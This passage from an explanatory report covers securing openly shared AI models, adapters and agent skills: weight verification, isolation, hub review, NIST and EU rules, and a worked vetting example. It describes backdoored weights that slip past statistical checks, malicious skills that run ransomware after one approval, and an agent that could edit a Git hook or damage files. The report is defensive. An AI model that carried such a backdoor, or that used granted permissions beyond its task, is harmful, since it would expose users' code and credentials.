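A match is strong evidence that the weights are a faithful conversion, but a mismatch may mean only that the user had the wrong settings. The differences between legitimate conversions could also hide small changes. In Liu and Tsai's tests, about 0.2% of the weights could change slightly without standing out, which would be 16 million weights in an eight-billion-parameter model. Their statistical test did not detect a more targeted change.

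A signature on the copy would not prove that it is faithful to the original, because a dishonest maker can sign an altered file. A perfect match also does not verify the chat template, which Liu and Tsai took from the published file, or rule out a backdoor in the original weights.

### Isolation and narrow permissions

Isolation limits the damage from an attack that other checks have missed. A user can run a model or agent in a container with access to one folder and no network connection. Malicious code inside the container can't read the user's passwords or contact its author unless it escapes. One version of the fake Qwen2 miner could escape from a container, so isolation depends on the settings and on keeping the software up to date.

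Network rules need as much care as the files, because malware can send stolen keys out through Hugging Face, as the ARTEX agent's malware did. It is safer to download and check the model, then run it offline.

Isolating a model does not prevent it from giving wrong answers. If a backdoored model in a sealed container writes insecure code, the code causes harm when somebody copies it out and uses it.

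An agent needs some access to be useful, so its user has to decide how much to grant. Li and colleagues point out that a skill doesn't have to make a binding declaration of the access it needs, so neither the user nor a checking tool can tell whether its permissions are too broad. They also criticise approval that stays in force after it is first given. In December 2025, researchers used a malicious skill to run real ransomware. After the user approved it once, the skill could write files, download code and open network connections without further approval.

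None of these studies measured how many users isolate models or agents. But Siddiq and colleagues found many developers complaining that managed hosting services restricted remote code, so some companies already impose isolation on users who didn't ask for it.

### Open publication or review first

Hugging Face lets anyone publish and scans the files, while OpenMMLab has a maintainer read each contribution first. The case for open publication is mainly that there are too many models to review by hand. About 1.15 million of the Hugging Face models in Erfan and colleagues' data dated from 2025, or over 3,100 a day. Reviewing them for ten minutes each would take more than 500 hours of work a day, and a ten-minute review wouldn't reveal a backdoor in the weights.

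Review would also burden small contributors more than large ones. A company can wait a week and assign someone to answer questions, but a volunteer who quantises a new model on the evening of its release, or fine-tunes one for a language with few speakers, might not bother with review. Reviewers under pressure would probably favour contributors they knew. Users would then depend more on a few large publishers, and the original developers often don't make the versions that people need to run models on laptops.

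Review before publication can prevent harm that would otherwise happen before a contribution is removed, as it did with the fake Privacy Filter. A reviewer would have needed only a minute to question why a model from an unknown account came with instructions to run `start.bat`. Review also makes each attempt take attackers more time, which matters when one account can publish hundreds of malicious skills.

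OpenAI reviewed ChatGPT plugins with automatic and human checks before publication. Few developers or users adopted the plugins, which Li and colleagues attribute to the programming skill they required and their limited abilities. The low adoption therefore isn't good evidence that review drives contributors away. OpenMMLab had only 16 repositories, so it is also a poor test of whether review works.

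Reviewers also make mistakes. AIR's test skill entered a public collection through a reviewed pull request. The attacker who altered Amazon Q's extension avoided review altogether.

Hubs could review only the contributions that can do the most damage. Even at the peak in April 2025, Hugging Face gained only about 163 repositories with custom code per day. About ten full-time reviewers could read them all at half an hour per repository. Updates would add to the work, but a company of Hugging Face's size could probably afford it. A language model could do a first check of skills. Holzbauer and colleagues' comparison of a skill with its surrounding project cost about one cent per skill, so checking all 86,800 skills then on Skills.sh would have cost under $1,000.

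Siddiq and colleagues favour stricter rules, including checks at upload and a default sandbox for custom code. These rules would change little for contributors who publish only safetensors weights, but they would delay people who invent new designs, who are often researchers without a large company behind them.

### Guidance and law

US government guidance supports most of these measures but doesn't require private companies to adopt them. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, published by the standards agency NIST in July 2024, advises organisations to verify the integrity and origin of any model they acquire, and to scan and test it before use. It gives the same advice for datasets, adapters and configuration settings.

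The National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in four other countries gave similar advice in *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (April 2024). They recommend checking signatures and hashes, and inspecting an imported model in a separate secure area before it enters the organisation's main network. Neither document explains how to find a backdoor in weights.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU to make them secure, fix flaws and keep an inventory of components. The duty to report flaws that attackers are exploiting began on 11 September 2026, and most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

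The Act largely exempts open-source volunteers. It doesn't cover software that developers supply outside any commercial activity, or people who contribute code to projects they aren't responsible for. Hosting software on an open repository doesn't by itself make a site responsible for it under the Act. Foundations and similar bodies that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter duties, such as adopting a security policy, and don't face fines.

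The company that puts a volunteer's work into a product is responsible instead, and must exercise due diligence over outside components, including open-source ones. It is less clear how the exemption applies to open-weight models. The Act defines open-source software as having openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Many open-weight models come with restrictions on use, and weights aren't source code in the ordinary sense.

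### Checking the running example

The developer has a quantised copy of a model, an adapter and a Git skill, all from strangers. She should vet the model first, because she will use it to test the other two.

She finds the original company's repository through the company's website, not through the link on the stranger's page. If the company has since released a quantised version, she can use that. Otherwise, the simplest solution is to make her own, since the company has published the full-precision weights and quantisation runs on an ordinary processor. She downloads a pinned version of the weights in safetensors format and converts it with an up-to-date copy of llama.cpp, so she no longer depends on the stranger or the stranger's chat template.

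If she prefers to keep the stranger's copy, she should record its hash, check the file's length for anything after the last tensor, and load the original company's template instead of the one in the file. Trying to rebuild the file would take more work than making a new one, and might fail even if the file is harmless. Either way, she has to trust the company's weights. If they contained a backdoor that appears only after quantisation, her own conversion would activate it.

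Next, she checks that the adapter is in safetensors format and that its repository doesn't ask her to run any Python files. If the adapter is an old pickle file, she opens it inside a container, using weights-only loading in a current version of PyTorch. She pins the adapter's version and reads what the author wrote about the training data, which may be very little.

Then she tests the adapter by giving the assistant the same programming tasks with and without it, on the exact quantised copy she will use. She varies the wording of her requests and checks the code for unfamiliar packages, unexpected web addresses and weaker security. These tests should show whether the adapter works on her copy and whether it is obviously harmful, but they can't rule out a backdoor whose trigger she didn't type. If the adapter improves the answers only slightly, she has a good reason to leave it out.

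The skill is the easiest contribution to read. The developer reads `SKILL.md` and every script, checks where each link leads, and asks whether each step relates to tidying and submitting code. She saves her own copy so that the author can't change it later, and pins the version of any package the skill installs.

She also removes the blanket approval for Git commands. The agent can view and prepare changes without her approval, but it needs her confirmation to discard work or send anything to a server, and the confirmation prompt should show the full command and address. She runs the agent in a container that holds only this project and can reach only her employer's Git server. The model runs on her laptop, so it doesn't need internet access.

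The agent could still misunderstand an instruction and damage files in the project, so she keeps a backup outside the container. Even with narrow permissions, a permitted command can be unsafe. For example, Git can be set to run a script whenever someone saves a change, and the agent might edit that script.

The adapter remains the least certain of the three. If it has a backdoor, the harm would probably come through normal-looking code that she asked for. Her colleagues should review that code as they would a new employee's, but they could miss an insecure line that looks like an ordinary mistake.
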